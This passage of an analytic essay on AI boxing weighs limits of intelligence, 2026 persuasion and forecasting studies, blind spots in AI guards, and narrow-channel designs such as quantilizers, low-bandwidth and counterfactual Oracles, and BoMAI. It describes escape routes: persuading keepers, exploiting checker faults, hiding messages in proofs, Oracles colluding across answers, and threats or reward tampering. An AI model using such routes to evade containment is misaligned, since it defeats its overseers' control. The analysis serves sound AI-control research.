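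However, most of the items on Yudkowsky's list depend on abilities that a builder can remove. Drugging, shooting or robbing someone requires a means of acting on the physical world, and bribing or annoying an opponent requires a way to communicate. Suppose a chess program can output only the square to move from and the square to move to. A separate machine rejects illegal moves and passes on the rest at fixed intervals, and the human opponent sees only the board. The program then cannot use most of the list. It can still choose moves that are likely to fool the opponent, but in a theoretically lost position every legal move has a winning reply.

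The misuse of circuits is harder to rule out because it depends on what the hardware can do, not on what its builders intended. *Rich domain* notes that gravity makes everything interact with everything. But an AI can't necessarily use every interaction. Arbital gives the example of a pebble thrown on Earth, which has some gravitational influence on the Moon. People think this influence is safe to ignore because no AI could isolate an effect that it could control. So instead of eliminating every interaction, which would be impossible, builders can try to show that the remaining ones are too weak or too disordered to use.

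Yudkowsky's own estimate leaves some room for this reply. Arbital makes "almost all" precise by proposing that people assign at least a one-in-three probability that a superintelligence is cognitively uncontainable if its options are more complicated than those of a machine that reports only whether mathematical statements are provable. One in three is far too high a risk for anyone deciding whether to switch on such a system, but it is also far from a claim that every such system would get out. According to the same entry, one approach to building an Oracle is to restrict its options so drastically that its domain becomes narrow even from the Oracle's own point of view, and a central difficulty is for people to know that the domain is this narrow with enough confidence to proceed.

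## The reply that intelligence is not omnipotence

Another reply to the pessimist is that some things will be impossible for an agent, or no easier for it than for anyone else, however intelligent it is. The proposed limits vary widely, from a theorem about secret messages to a hunch about company directors. A proved limit fails only where its assumptions are false. A physical limit also depends on our having the laws of physics right. One clever idea could overturn a conjectured limit, and a far more intelligent agent would be more likely than we are to find it.

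### A message that no intelligence can read

The strongest example comes from cryptography. A one-time pad is a list of random letters, at least as long as the message, that the sender and recipient share in advance and use only once. To encrypt the message, the sender numbers the alphabet from A = 0 to Z = 25, adds each letter of the message to the corresponding letter of the pad, and subtracts 26 from any total above 25.

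Suppose the message is a single letter, Y for yes or N for no, and an eavesdropper intercepts the letter H, which is number 7. If the message was Y (24), the pad letter must have been J (9), because 24 + 9 = 33 and 33 − 26 = 7. If the message was N (13), the pad letter must have been U (20), because 13 + 20 is also 33. The sender chose the pad letter at random, so J and U were equally likely, each with probability 1/26. If the eavesdropper thought beforehand that the answer was 70% likely to be yes, then by Bayes' rule

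P(Y | H) = (0.7 × 1/26) / (0.7 × 1/26 + 0.3 × 1/26) = 0.7.

The eavesdropper has learned nothing about the answer, because H is equally likely whatever the answer was. The same reasoning works for a message of any length, and Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, published the general proof in 1949. The proof doesn't depend on the eavesdropper's computing power or ingenuity, so a superintelligence could do no better than anyone else.

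But the theorem about one-time pads covers very little. A pad hides a message's content, but not its length or the fact that somebody sent it. The theorem also assumes that the pad is random, secret and never reused. Soviet agencies reused some of their pads in the 1940s, which let American codebreakers read part of the traffic. A one-time pad could stop a boxed AI from learning a secret, but it would not restrict what the AI sends out.

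### The energy needed to try every key

Most encryption reuses a short key, so in principle an attacker can try every key until one works. A 256-bit key is a string of 256 zeros and ones, so there are 2^256 possible keys, or about 1.16 × 10^77.

The physicist Rolf Landauer argued in 1961 that erasing one bit of information releases at least kT ln 2 of energy as heat, where k is Boltzmann's constant (1.38 × 10^−23 joules per kelvin) and T is the temperature of the surroundings. An ordinary computer overwrites at least one bit whenever it moves from one key to the next. At 2.7 kelvin, the temperature of empty space, each overwritten bit costs at least

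1.38 × 10^−23 × 2.7 × 0.693 ≈ 2.6 × 10^−23 joules.

Multiplying by the number of keys gives about 3 × 10^54 joules. The Sun emits roughly 1.2 × 10^34 joules a year, so counting through the keys would use its entire output for about 2.5 × 10^20 years, or about 18 billion times the age of the universe. An attacker would on average find the key halfway through, which would only halve these figures, and testing each key would take far more energy than counting to it.

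This limit is less firm than Shannon's, because it applies only to irreversible computing, in which the machine destroys information. Charles Bennett showed in 1973 that a computer can in principle avoid destroying information by keeping every step reversible. A reversible machine would still have to work through up to 10^77 keys. A quantum computer would need far fewer steps, about 2.7 × 10^38, using a search method that Lov Grover published in 1996. At a billion steps a second, the quantum search would still take more than 10^21 years, and a million such machines together would be only a thousand times faster. So trying every key is hopeless on any machine that physicists know how to describe.

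### The shortcut that nobody has found

None of this shows that the cipher is safe, since an attacker might not need to try every key. AES-256, a widely used cipher with 256-bit keys, mixes the key and the message in a fixed series of steps. Someone might find a pattern in those steps that reveals the key. Specialists have looked for one for decades, and an attack that Bogdanov, Khovratovich and Rechberger published in 2011 reduces the work by a factor of only about three. But nobody has proved that a much better attack is impossible. A general proof that ciphers with short keys can resist every fast method would also settle whether P equals NP, a famous open problem in mathematics.

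The security of AES-256 is a conjecture, and most of the evidence for it is that clever people have tried to break the cipher and failed. Their failure is good evidence that clever people can't break it, but much weaker evidence that an agent far better at mathematics couldn't.

This worry is no longer remote. In *Tetlock Among the Machines* (Telling the Future, 2026), a forecaster writes that he had doubted language models could produce insights near the frontier of human knowledge, but changed his mind once they began to solve important open problems in mathematics. An AI's proof still needs checking. If the AI writes it in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, people only have to confirm that the formal statement means what they intended. Otherwise, mathematicians have to check the argument themselves.

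Solving an open problem elsewhere in mathematics is far from breaking AES-256. Still, anyone who trusts a box to contain an AI because the AI couldn't break a cipher is assuming that no shortcut exists, or that the AI won't find it. That assumption is probably right, but nobody can calculate the odds as we could for a search through every key.

### Chaos and pinball

Even with unlimited computing power, an agent may lack the information it needs. In *Superintelligence is not omniscience*, Jeffrey Heninger and Aysja Johnson of the research group AI Impacts argue that this makes many predictions impossible. They imagine a superintelligence with as much memory and computing power as you like, limited only by the laws of physics, and ask whether it could predict the future as Laplace thought a vast enough intellect could.

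Their answer depends on chaos. In a chaotic system, small uncertainties grow exponentially, so approximate knowledge of the present soon becomes useless for predicting the future. They say that after about ten days, weather simulations do worse than a guess based on the local historical climate.

Their investigation also uses the example of pinball, and a simplified calculation shows why a pinball is so hard to predict. Suppose a ball heads for a round bumper, and our estimate of its path is off by a small sideways distance δ. The ball will hit the bumper at a slightly different point than we expect, so it will bounce off at a different angle. If a is the radius of the bumper plus the radius of the ball, the error in the angle is about 2δ/a. By the time the ball has travelled a distance L to the next bumper, the sideways error is about 2Lδ/a. With L = 20 centimetres and a = 4 centimetres,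 each bounce multiplies the error by about ten.

An initial error the width of an atom, about 10^−10 metres, therefore becomes a centimetre after eight bounces. After nine, it is ten centimetres, and we can no longer predict which bumper the ball will hit. Measuring the ball a thousand times more precisely would gain only three more bounces. Heisenberg's uncertainty principle also limits such precision, so greater intelligence can't extend the forecast indefinitely.

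Heninger and Johnson accept that a superintelligence might find patterns in chaos that people have missed, and that the statistics of a chaotic system are often predictable even when its exact course isn't. They say that single neurons and small networks of neurons can behave chaotically, but that whether the brain as a whole does is partly an open question. They think chaos probably makes some important aspects of human behaviour unpredictable, which might make people harder to manipulate.

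The usual answer is that an agent can steer a system it cannot predict, as an expert pinball player does with the flippers. One reader of *Superintelligence is not omniscience* went further and described chaotic systems as steerable because their sensitivity lets a tiny push have a large effect. Others replied that this works only if the agent keeps its access to the system. The effects of a push soon get lost in the chaos if nobody monitors them, and another agent with faster reactions can cancel the push.

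That exchange is more useful to someone designing a box than the original argument. An AI that gives one answer and never learns the result can't adjust to what happens. It would have to predict the effects of its answer, and chaos limits how well it could do that. But it could still recommend a plan that works under most conditions, or one that tells the people carrying it out to watch the results and adjust. Those people would then be steering for it, much as Alice would by building a machine she doesn't understand.

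### Long-term strategy

Barak and Edelman, in *AI will change the world, but won't take it over*, apply a similar argument to human affairs. They assume that AI systems will far outperform people in many fields, including software engineering and hacking. They doubt this would give the systems much advantage in long-term strategy, where the outcome depends on many agents over many years. Forecasts get worse as the horizon lengthens, until a sophisticated model does no better than a simple rule of thumb, and beyond that point extra intelligence is of little use.

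Barak and Edelman compare two firms. One has a human chief executive with AI engineers and advisers, and the other has an AI in charge. The AI executive might choose a strategy with no short explanation, as a chess program might sacrifice its queen after searching a vast tree of replies. They think such strategies would rarely be worthwhile in a world as unpredictable as ours. The human-led firm could get most of the benefit of AI from systems that do short, checkable tasks. On this view, the relevant contest is between an AI with long-term goals and people with powerful AI tools of their own, since people defending themselves will have such tools.

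As evidence, Barak and Edelman cite the scores of Swedish men on army entrance tests. Chief executives of firms with at least 250 employees scored about 0.85 standard deviations above average, and doctors about 1.2. If processing information quickly were the key to leadership, they would expect leaders to come from the top 0.1%, about three standard deviations above average. This is weak evidence about superintelligence. The data cover only humans, and boards also choose executives for their contacts, confidence and experience. Even if an extra standard deviation of human ability makes little difference, an agent outside the human range might have a large advantage.

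One reader pointed out that an AI needs only a single long-term strategy that works, so showing that most elaborate strategies fail isn't enough. Another thought the essay's division between jobs was wrong, since mathematicians may pursue a programme for decades while many executives think mainly about the next quarter. The essay is also dated on reinforcement learning, which trains a system through rewards. When Barak and Edelman wrote, the method had had little success outside games and other simple settings, but developers now use it routinely to train general-purpose models.

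The main difficulty for boxing is that escape need not be a long-term project. Hacking is a short task with a clear test of success, and Barak and Edelman expect AI to excel at such tasks. Their argument gives some reason to doubt that an escaped AI would run the world, but much less reason to think that it couldn't escape. Boxing gets more support from their suggestion that people could use short-term AI tools to build far more secure systems than they can build now.

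### The predicted ceilings

Barak and Edelman's argument is hard to test because nobody has run the two firms. In 2025, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made a more testable claim in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*. They argued that few real-world cognitive tasks allow AI to outperform people by as much as it does in chess. They thought that in many other tasks, much of the error is "irreducible" because the events are partly random, and human performance is already close to the limit.

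They named forecasting and persuasion as two such areas. They predicted that AI "will not be able to meaningfully outperform trained humans", particularly teams and especially those using simple automated tools, at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections. They made the same prediction for persuading people to act against their own self-interest. They admitted that it was unclear how much allowance to make for minor human failings such as limited patience.

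Narayanan and Kapoor say that controlling AI is much more tractable if AI systems won't be meaningfully more capable than people working with AI, especially if superhuman persuasion is an unfounded worry. If they are wrong about these limits on AI capability, they have one less reason to be optimistic about control. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a reply to their essay, says their predictions about forecasting and persuasion have already been falsified or soon will be. We can check those predictions against two sets of results from 2026.

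### Persuasion in 2026

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 18,978 conversations and 6,923 people to persuade. In the first three, each participant rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a person or an AI without being told which, and rated it again. The researchers measured each persuader's effect against a control group that chatted with an AI about a non-political topic.

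The human persuaders had strong incentives. They included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who chose the topics, did about eight hours of paid research, and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The results, pooled across the studies, were as follows.

| Human persuaders | Their effect on attitudes (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Random online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
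| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Top tenth of a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |

Hackenburg and colleagues then gave 43 of the debaters two four-hour sessions with a coaching tool that let them practise against the AI and see what it would have written at any point in their old conversations. The debaters improved by about one point, which could have been chance, and the AI still beat them by 4.1 points.

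Holding the AI to human message length and speed did close the gap. It had been writing 294 words per message almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. With the limits in place, its lead over the coached debaters fell to 0.0 points (95% confidence interval −1.7 to 1.6), and it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation, down from 37. Across groups, the number of claims predicted persuasion well, and inaccurate claims were about as persuasive as accurate ones.

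In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for years increased the average donation by 6.6 pence over the control group. The AI increased it by 21.3 pence, more than three times as much.

This is strong evidence that trained people are not already close to the limit of persuasion, at least in writing. It also counts against one of Narayanan and Kapoor's reasons, that the human disadvantage in speed is irrelevant in most areas, because speed and volume seem to explain most of the AI's lead here. They could reply that the experiment left out the "simple automated tools", since the researchers disabled copying and pasting, so a debater couldn't send a prepared answer.

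But the experiment doesn't test the prediction as Narayanan and Kapoor worded it. Changing your mind about a policy requires no sacrifice. Giving away a £1 bonus is a small one, but they had already dismissed an earlier test in which people could give up £20, on the grounds that people often donate to charity voluntarily. Nobody in these experiments acted against their own interests in any serious way, so the reply that the prediction about persuasion has been falsified goes too far.

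The effects also faded. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again in September 2026, between five and ten months after the policy conversations, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable, and neither the AI nor the humans had a detectable effect on a new donation. This fading is little reassurance for someone guarding a boxed AI, because a guard who lets it out once may have no chance to reconsider.

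A keeper would also differ from these participants, who were strangers taking a paid survey. Nobody had warned them that their partner might be dangerous or told them never to agree. The finding about speed may be more useful. A channel limited to about 50 words every minute and a half would have removed the current systems' advantage over expert debaters, but the keeper would still have faced something as persuasive as an expert debater. The experiment can't show how a far more intelligent agent would use the same 50 words.

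### Forecasting in 2026

On 5 September 2026, an AI won the Metaculus Cup, a seasonal forecasting contest, for the first time. Other AIs came second and fifth, according to the Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. Over about four months, hundreds of entrants had given probabilities on questions such as whether an American state would restrict data centres or how much Brent crude would cost. Forecasts earned more points the longer they stayed close to the truth. The winning bot's developer estimated he had spent less than 150 hours and a couple of thousand dollars on it.

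The result is impressive but doesn't settle the matter. As the Hindustan Times notes, the people who enter aren't necessarily the world's best. They also compete as individuals, whereas Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction was particularly about teams, and forecasting oil prices is different from forecasting elections. Rankings can mislead too. *AI forecasting in 2026* reports that one of Metaculus's own bots came 33rd out of 1,130 in the spring cup, but also 33rd out of the 54 who had answered more than three-quarters of the questions.

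Metaculus ran a fairer test of the prediction between January and April 2026. It combined the forecasts of ten professional forecasters, did the same for leading bots, and compared the two teams on 99 questions. A score of zero would have meant equal accuracy, and a negative score would have meant the professionals were more accurate. The bots scored −1.25 (95% confidence interval −4.87 to 2.37), up from −20.03 in the second quarter of 2025. The professionals' lead as a team had shrunk from a clear one to one that could be due to chance. Individually, nine of the ten professionals still beat every bot.

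Another comparison supports the same conclusion. In July, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that the best AI systems had probably caught up with superforecasters, people with exceptional forecasting records. In *Not So Fast*, Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' services, objected that the institute had compared improving machines with a human baseline that had not been updated since 2024. The objection is reasonable, although the company has an obvious interest in making it.

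Narayanan and Kapoor predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people. Parity is consistent with that, but we would also see it briefly if AI were on its way past them. Scott Alexander's *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?*, on Astral Codex Ten, considers both possibilities. The case for a ceiling comes from a 2010 study of sports results and film takings, in which prediction markets beat simple statistical models by only 3 to 6%. Alexander replies that sport is a poor guide to politics because leagues deliberately keep it unpredictable by making teams as equal as they can. He puts the chance that AI will go far beyond the best people at about 70%. The next few years of tournaments should show whether he is right.

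These contests also leave out the forecasts an agent trying to escape a box would need most, which are about what would happen if it took one action rather than another. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that when the Forecasting Research Institute tested conditional questions, about a year earlier, AI systems did significantly worse on them than on ordinary ones. Experts told Alexander that AI was probably still behind the best superforecasters at this, though they expected it to improve gradually.

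### Superhuman Go programs that lose to amateurs

Go is a vivid example of the limits of intelligence, because machines had seemed unbeatable at it. KataGo is a freely available Go program that plays far better than any human. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2023), Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained a second program solely to beat KataGo. The second program loses to human amateurs, yet it won more than 97% of its games against KataGo running at superhuman settings. Its main method was to get KataGo to form a large ring of stones and then surround the ring, a danger that KataGo failed to detect until too late.

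People could learn the trick. The *Financial Times* reported in February 2023 that Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur and one of the researchers, had won 14 of 15 games against KataGo without a computer's help during play. So a program can be superhuman on average and still have a blind spot that a much weaker player can exploit, even without the handicap stones that weaker Go players usually receive.

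The blind spot was also hard to repair. Tseng, McLean and colleagues tested three remedies in *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024): a version of KataGo that its developers had trained on hand-made examples of the trap, another that the researchers trained through repeated rounds of attack and defence, and a third that they built on a different kind of neural network. Some resisted the old attacks, but newly trained attackers beat all three, mostly with variations on the same trap.

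A confined AI could have blind spots too, but the people confining it could rely on one only if they could find it in advance and the AI couldn't notice and correct it. The researchers found KataGo's by training an attacker against a fixed copy of it over a very large number of games, and the amateur then used what the attacker had discovered. KataGo also couldn't work out during a match why it kept losing, whereas a person would, and a far more intelligent agent presumably would too.

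The result is more worrying if the builders use an AI system as a guard to check a prisoner's outputs. That system may also have blind spots, and the prisoner may be better than anyone at finding them. The failed repairs suggest that the builders couldn't count on removing these blind spots, even after learning of them.

### Limited, and limited enough to be held

The reply is right that no agent would be omnipotent, and few careful pessimists deny it. But a limited agent may still be far more capable than the people overseeing it. One reader of *Superintelligence is not omniscience* gave the example of an AI that could do whatever ten trillion unusually smart people could do, each working at a hundred times human speed. It couldn't predict next month's weather or break a one-time pad, but its abilities would still vastly exceed ours.

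A limit can contain an agent only if it blocks every escape route. The best-established limits tend to be the narrowest, and those that would block the most routes, such as a ceiling on persuasion or strategy, are the least certain. Evidence from 2026 weakened the case for a ceiling on persuasion.

Suppose an agent is locked in a box that opens only when someone enters a random 256-bit password. No agent will ever guess the password, and we can be about as sure of that as of anything in physics. But the agent might persuade someone who knows the password to type it in, or find a fault in the software that checks it. The password would be enough to hold the agent only if guessing were all it could do.

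## The reply that few enough possible actions leave no winning move

A weak chess player can sometimes beat a far stronger opponent by leaving it with very few moves. Gillen's *Some data from LeelaPieceOdds* (2025) analyses games between people and the superhuman chess program Leela. In a comment on it, a novice who had played perhaps fifteen ordinary games described beating Leela when it started without its bishops and knights. This took nine games and about 40 minutes. By the end, Leela had lost most of its remaining pieces in exchanges. In an ending where Leela had only a king and a rook, for example, the novice could check every possible move, at most 22 (eight for the king and fourteen for the rook), and confirm that none was dangerous. Another player agreed that the game is usually over by this stage, but had learned to stay careful because Leela had forced a stalemate a couple of times.

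Leela was no worse at chess in these endings than at the start. Its strength comes from finding good moves among many possibilities, and only a few were left. Builders might be able to limit an AI in the same way by allowing it so few actions that people can check them all.

### Counting the possible messages

Suppose a boxed AI can affect the world only by sending n bits, and people decide beforehand what they will do on receiving each possible message. Each bit has two possible values, so there are 2^n possible messages and at most 2^n courses of action. If people have vetted all of these actions, greater intelligence would help the AI choose among them but would not let it bring about one that people have not vetted.

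For example, a city's engineers might write sixteen plans for flood defences and ask an AI which is best. The answer is a number from 0 to 15, which takes four bits. If the engineers would accept any of the sixteen, the worst a hostile AI can do is pick the least good one.

The number of possible messages grows very quickly with their length.

| Output | Bits | Possible messages | Time to vet them at an hour each |
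|---|---|---|---|
| One yes-or-no answer | 1 | 2 | 2 hours |
| A choice among 16 plans | 4 | 16 | 16 hours |
| Twenty yes-or-no answers | 20 | 1,048,576 | 120 years |
| 1,000 characters of text | 4,755 | about 10^1431 | about 10^1427 years |

The last row assumes an alphabet of 26 letters and a space, so each character carries log₂ 27 ≈ 4.755 bits. A thousand characters is about 170 words, so nobody could vet every short letter an AI might write.

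The count has to include everything about the output that the AI controls and people could react to. If the flood-defence AI may also fail to answer, there are seventeen possible messages. Timing can add more, since an AI that can answer yes or no during any second of a minute has 120 possible messages, or almost seven bits. Builders can remove the choice of timing by holding every answer back until a fixed time.

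*What can you do with an Unfriendly AI?*, a 2010 post by the AI researcher Paul Christiano, applies the idea to a genie whose answers pass through a filter. If the filter lets through a proof of a famous conjecture, even a valid proof could contain an encoded threat. But if the filter reports only whether the genie succeeded, people can "explicitly consider everything the genie can do".

A critic commenting on Christiano's follow-up post, *Motivating optimization processes*, argued that a much smarter adversary would always see some consequence that people had missed. Christiano answered that cryptographers already establish security against extremely powerful opponents. In his view, anyone who says he can't beat an AI at some game is making a claim about the game, so they need to show what is wrong with the game, not just how clever the AI is. One reader liked this answer but suspected that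 most people on the forum would still doubt that Christiano knew which game he was playing.

That doubt is weaker for a four-bit channel than for most boxes, because the rules are so simple. The builders could still be wrong that the AI has no other way to affect the world, or that all sixteen plans are safe. But they can look for both mistakes before they switch the AI on, without having to guess what it will think of.

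### Choosing among random drafts

Vetting every message is impractical well before twenty bits, but people may be able to limit the risk without it. Suppose a team of engineers writes drafts of a plan, and a draft taken at random would cause a disaster with probability p. The team writes 2^n drafts. The AI, which had no part in writing them, picks one by sending n bits. Even an AI that wants a disaster needs at least one draft that would lead to it, and the chance that there is one is no greater than the sum of the separate chances:

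P(disaster) ≤ 2^n × p.

If n = 10 and p is one in a billion, the risk is at most 1,024 × 10^−9, or about one in a million. This bound holds however clever or hostile the AI is, and even if the engineers tend to repeat each other's mistakes.

The value of p is hard to know. To be 95% confident from testing alone that fewer than one draft in a billion is dangerous, engineers would have to try about three billion drafts without a disaster. They would therefore have to rely mostly on arguments about how the drafts come about. The value of p must also reflect how people will actually use the drafts. If people trust the AI's choice and carry it out less carefully than they would a random draft, the real risk is higher than calculated.

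Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed a kind of agent, the "quantilizer", that obeys the same inequality. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) announced quantilizers as a safer alternative to maximisers, which always take the highest-scoring action. A maximiser told to make money on the stock market would take the most profitable action even if a side effect was a crash.

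A quantilizer starts from a distribution of ordinary actions, such as those a person might take. It ranks them by score and picks at random from the best fraction q. In the worst case, every disastrous action is in that fraction, so the probability of disaster rises from p for an ordinary action to p/q. If q = 1/1,024, a one-in-a-billion risk becomes about one in a million, as it does when an AI chooses among 1,024 drafts.

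A quantilizer gives the same bound as letting an AI choose among drafts that other people wrote, but it is not a hard constraint. Its bound holds only if the system chooses at random from the top fraction, which depends on how the system works inside. Having the AI choose among drafts limits its options, so the bound holds whatever the AI's goals are.

Both bounds weaken quickly with repeated use. An AI that answers one yes-or-no question a day sends 365 bits in a year, and so chooses among 2^365 ≈ 7.5 × 10^109 possible sequences of answers. Suppose a random sequence has a one-in-a-billion chance of leading to disaster. The bound on the risk passes 100% on the thirtieth day, because 2^30 is slightly more than a billion. From then on the bound is useless, though a disaster might still be very unlikely.

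Vetting each day's yes or no separately would not solve this, because answers that are harmless individually might be harmful together. A year of daily answers carries as much information as a 76-character sentence, which is long enough to tell someone to do something foolish.

### Oracles that choose from a list

Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, base a design on the counting argument. As a worst case, they assume that the system is arbitrarily intelligent, gets the highest possible reward for escaping, and could write at least one message that would eventually lead to its release. Their "low-bandwidth Oracle" may answer only from a list that contains no such message. In the extreme case, the list is yes and no. For more general answers, they suggest estimating the length of the shortest dangerous message and allowing only shorter ones. This is much less secure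 than a list that people have read, because the estimate would be a guess about what a superintelligence could do with a few words.

One of their examples is a list of companies, from which the Oracle names the one whose shares will do best over the next week. If the list has |L| companies and the Oracle's choice finishes in place r, its reward is

R = (|L| − r) / (|L| − 1).

With sixteen companies, the Oracle earns 1 for naming the best, 14/15 for naming the second best, and 0 for naming the worst. But investors who hear the answer may buy that company's shares and make the answer come true. Armstrong and O'Rourke say the worst questions are those where the Oracle can make an unlikely answer likely just by giving it, since it would then be deciding what happens. Even then, it could decide only among the sixteen companies.

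The design also requires an Oracle that cares only about the reward for its next answer. One that cared about later rewards might give a series of answers that were each safe alone but let it escape when people combined them. Using several Oracles doesn't necessarily help. Suppose people are confident that any five-bit message is safe, but their question has 1,024 possible answers, so they ask one Oracle for the first five bits and another for the last five. They have vetted the 32 possible messages from each Oracle, but not the 1,024 possible combinations. Both Oracles would gain from a combined message that got them released. Armstrong and O'Rourke therefore recommend questions that break into small parts, so that people can check each part, reward it and shut down that Oracle before asking for the next.

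Only one of these requirements, the list, is a hard constraint. An Oracle's indifference to later rewards depends on its goals, and boxing was supposed to make those goals irrelevant. Someone who asks one question and then destroys the machine doesn't need this indifference, but gets only one answer.

Armstrong and O'Rourke's other design, the "counterfactual Oracle", doesn't limit the length of the answer. Occasionally, nobody ever reads the answer, and an automatic system later rewards the Oracle according to whether the answer turned out to be right. The rest of the time, people read the answer but the Oracle gets no reward, so it gains nothing by manipulating them. This design controls the Oracle's incentives but doesn't restrict which answers it can give, so the design would fail if the Oracle wanted something other than its reward.

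### The provability oracle

Yudkowsky's *Zermelo-Fraenkel provability oracle* reaches a stricter design through a dialogue. Alice wants to build an AI that only answers questions, and she restricts it further as Bob thinks of ways it could go wrong. They end up with an AI that uses Zermelo–Fraenkel set theory, the usual axioms for mathematics, to look for proofs of statements that people have chosen. Nobody sees the proof, but a separate program checks it and outputs 1 if it is valid and 0 otherwise.

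If the checker works, the AI controls at most one bit. When a statement has no proof, the output is 0 whatever the AI does, so the AI can affect the output only by choosing whether to supply a proof when one exists.

*Relevant limited AI*, an entry on LessWrong's wiki, describes a similar oracle in a shielded box, with a checker whose exact code the AI doesn't know. According to the entry, people may know every kind of option open to an AI under such restrictions. But the checker has to read everything the AI writes, so the argument holds only if the AI can't exploit a fault in the checker.

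### A sealed room and a short horizon

A different approach lets the AI write freely but removes its incentive to seek anything outside the box. Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2019) propose such a system, Boxed Myopic Artificial Intelligence (BoMAI), in *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence*.

BoMAI runs on a computer in a sealed room with a human operator. It prints text on a screen, and the operator types replies and gives it rewards between 0 and 1. If the operator presses the button to open the door, the episode ends before the door opens, and BoMAI gets no reward for the remaining steps. It chooses actions only to maximise its reward in the current episode. It can't affect the outside world until the door opens, and by then that episode's rewards are fixed, so power over the outside world would be no use to it.

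BoMAI has to learn how its situation works, and could get it wrong. For example, it might conclude that its reward is the number stored in the computer's memory, which someone could alter after the operator had left, rather than the number the operator typed in. If nobody has ever tampered with the memory, both theories fit its experience equally well. BoMAI might then try to trick the operator into having the memory changed.

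Cohen and colleagues try to prevent this by making BoMAI favour theories that need little memory to predict what happens during an episode. A theory that uses ℓ cells of memory starts with a weight proportional to β^ℓ, where β is between 0 and 1. If β = 0.1, each extra cell divides the starting weight by ten. A theory that needs twenty more cells to keep track of events outside the room therefore starts with a weight 10^20 times smaller than that of a theory that doesn't track them.

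Under several assumptions, BoMAI provably ends up using only theories that give it no reason to influence the outside world, with a probability that approaches 1 as β approaches 0.

- The truth about the world is among the theories that BoMAI considers.
- Any sufficiently accurate theory that would give BoMAI outside ambitions takes more memory than the truth.
- Nobody has tampered with the computer.

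The first assumption makes BoMAI impossible to run in practice, because it would have to simulate the entire world along with many alternatives. Cohen and colleagues compare it to minimax, the idealised way of playing chess that came before practical chess programs. As evidence for the assumption about memory, they note that among the better programs on a public leaderboard for learning tasks, those that dealt with larger environments used more memory. This is only weak evidence that the assumption would hold for a model of the world.

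The proof also guarantees only that BoMAI will eventually become safe, not by when. Cohen and colleagues expect that, well before BoMAI knows enough about the outside world to make elaborate plans, it will learn that opening the door ends its rewards. That seems plausible, but their argument for it is informal and not part of the proof.

Even a BoMAI with no outside ambitions could give bad advice, because it would try to convince the operator, and convincing advice is not always right. Cohen and colleagues think this is tolerable because people could find the errors and try again. They take more seriously the possibility that BoMAI would demand a high reward by threatening to cause damage outside the room. They reply that it could carry out such a threat only through the operator, who could defeat it by doing nothing after leaving the room. This is a good reply when the operator knows there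 is a threat. But people would build BoMAI to get advice they could use, and the room does not stop them from acting on harmful advice once the door is open. Their safety then depends on whether BoMAI had the motives its designers intended.

### Safe boxes that nobody wants

The main objection to narrow channels is that any output narrow enough to be safe may be too narrow to be useful. *Relevant limited AI* points out that nobody has described a way to save the world by knowing which statements are provable in set theory. People also couldn't all agree to build only provability oracles, because humanity isn't coordinated enough to keep to one kind of AI indefinitely. At the end of Yudkowsky's dialogue, Bob agrees that Alice's system might work but complains that it has become useless.

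To estimate the trade-off roughly, suppose the quality of the drafts follows a bell curve and an honest AI always picks the best. On average, the best of 16 drafts is about 1.8 standard deviations better than a typical one, the best of 1,024 about 3.2, and the best of 1,048,576 about 4.9. Going from 10 bits to 20 therefore increases the benefit by about half, but it multiplies the bound on the risk by 1,024, from about one in a million to about one in a thousand if p is one in a billion. On these assumptions, most of the benefit comes from the first few bits, and a cautious user would stop there. But choosing among human drafts can't produce an invention that no human would draft in a billion attempts.

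Carlsmith gives several reasons to expect that people wouldn't stop there. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, he argues that control over an AI's options must keep pace with its capabilities. A limit on output has an advantage here because four bits give sixteen messages however capable the sender is. But the mechanism that enforces the limit still has to withstand a more capable system, which also has more to offer anyone who loosens the limit.

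Carlsmith expects strong incentives to scale up the most advanced systems, and warns that safety methods that can't scale with them may become obsolete. He also thinks people and institutions will probably want AI systems with long-term goals, to automate long-term tasks such as running companies and managing scientific experiments. An AI with short-term goals could do parts of this work under human direction, but competition would push people to automate more of it. This is a problem for BoMAI and for any low-bandwidth Oracle that answers more than one question, since both depend on the system having only short-term goals.

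Gillen expects similar pressure within a single project. When a boxed AI fails to solve the problem its developers care about, Gillen thinks they will "inevitably" train it to be cleverer and give it more tools, even as it looks more and more able to escape. "Inevitably" is too strong, because developers who understood the danger might refuse. But the people running high-security laboratories and nuclear facilities also had good reasons to be careful, and Carlsmith finds the safety record of those places far from comforting.

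### Long answers that leave no choice

People could get more from a narrow box by asking questions whose answers are valuable and easy to check. *Pivotal acts using an unaligned AGI*, a LessWrong response to Yudkowsky's *AGI Ruin*, develops this idea by proposing to choose questions that have only one acceptable answer and to release an answer only if a program can prove it correct.

Suppose people ask for the prime factors of 8,051 in ascending order. The only correct answer is 83 and 97, and a checker can confirm it by multiplying the two numbers and testing that each is prime. The AI can give this answer or fail to give it, so it has two options. It would have the same two options if the number were 600 digits long, even though writing out the factors would take about 2,000 bits. The counting argument therefore requires the checker to accept only a small number of different answers, but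 those answers can be long.

Most questions have many correct answers. A proof can use any letters for its variables, and its steps can often be reordered, so a hostile AI could use these choices to send a message. In the discussion of *What can you do with an Unfriendly AI?*, one reader described the aim as removing every degree of freedom except correctness. *Pivotal acts using an unaligned AGI* proposes doing this by asking the AI for the shortest correct answer and, if several are equally short, the first alphabetically.

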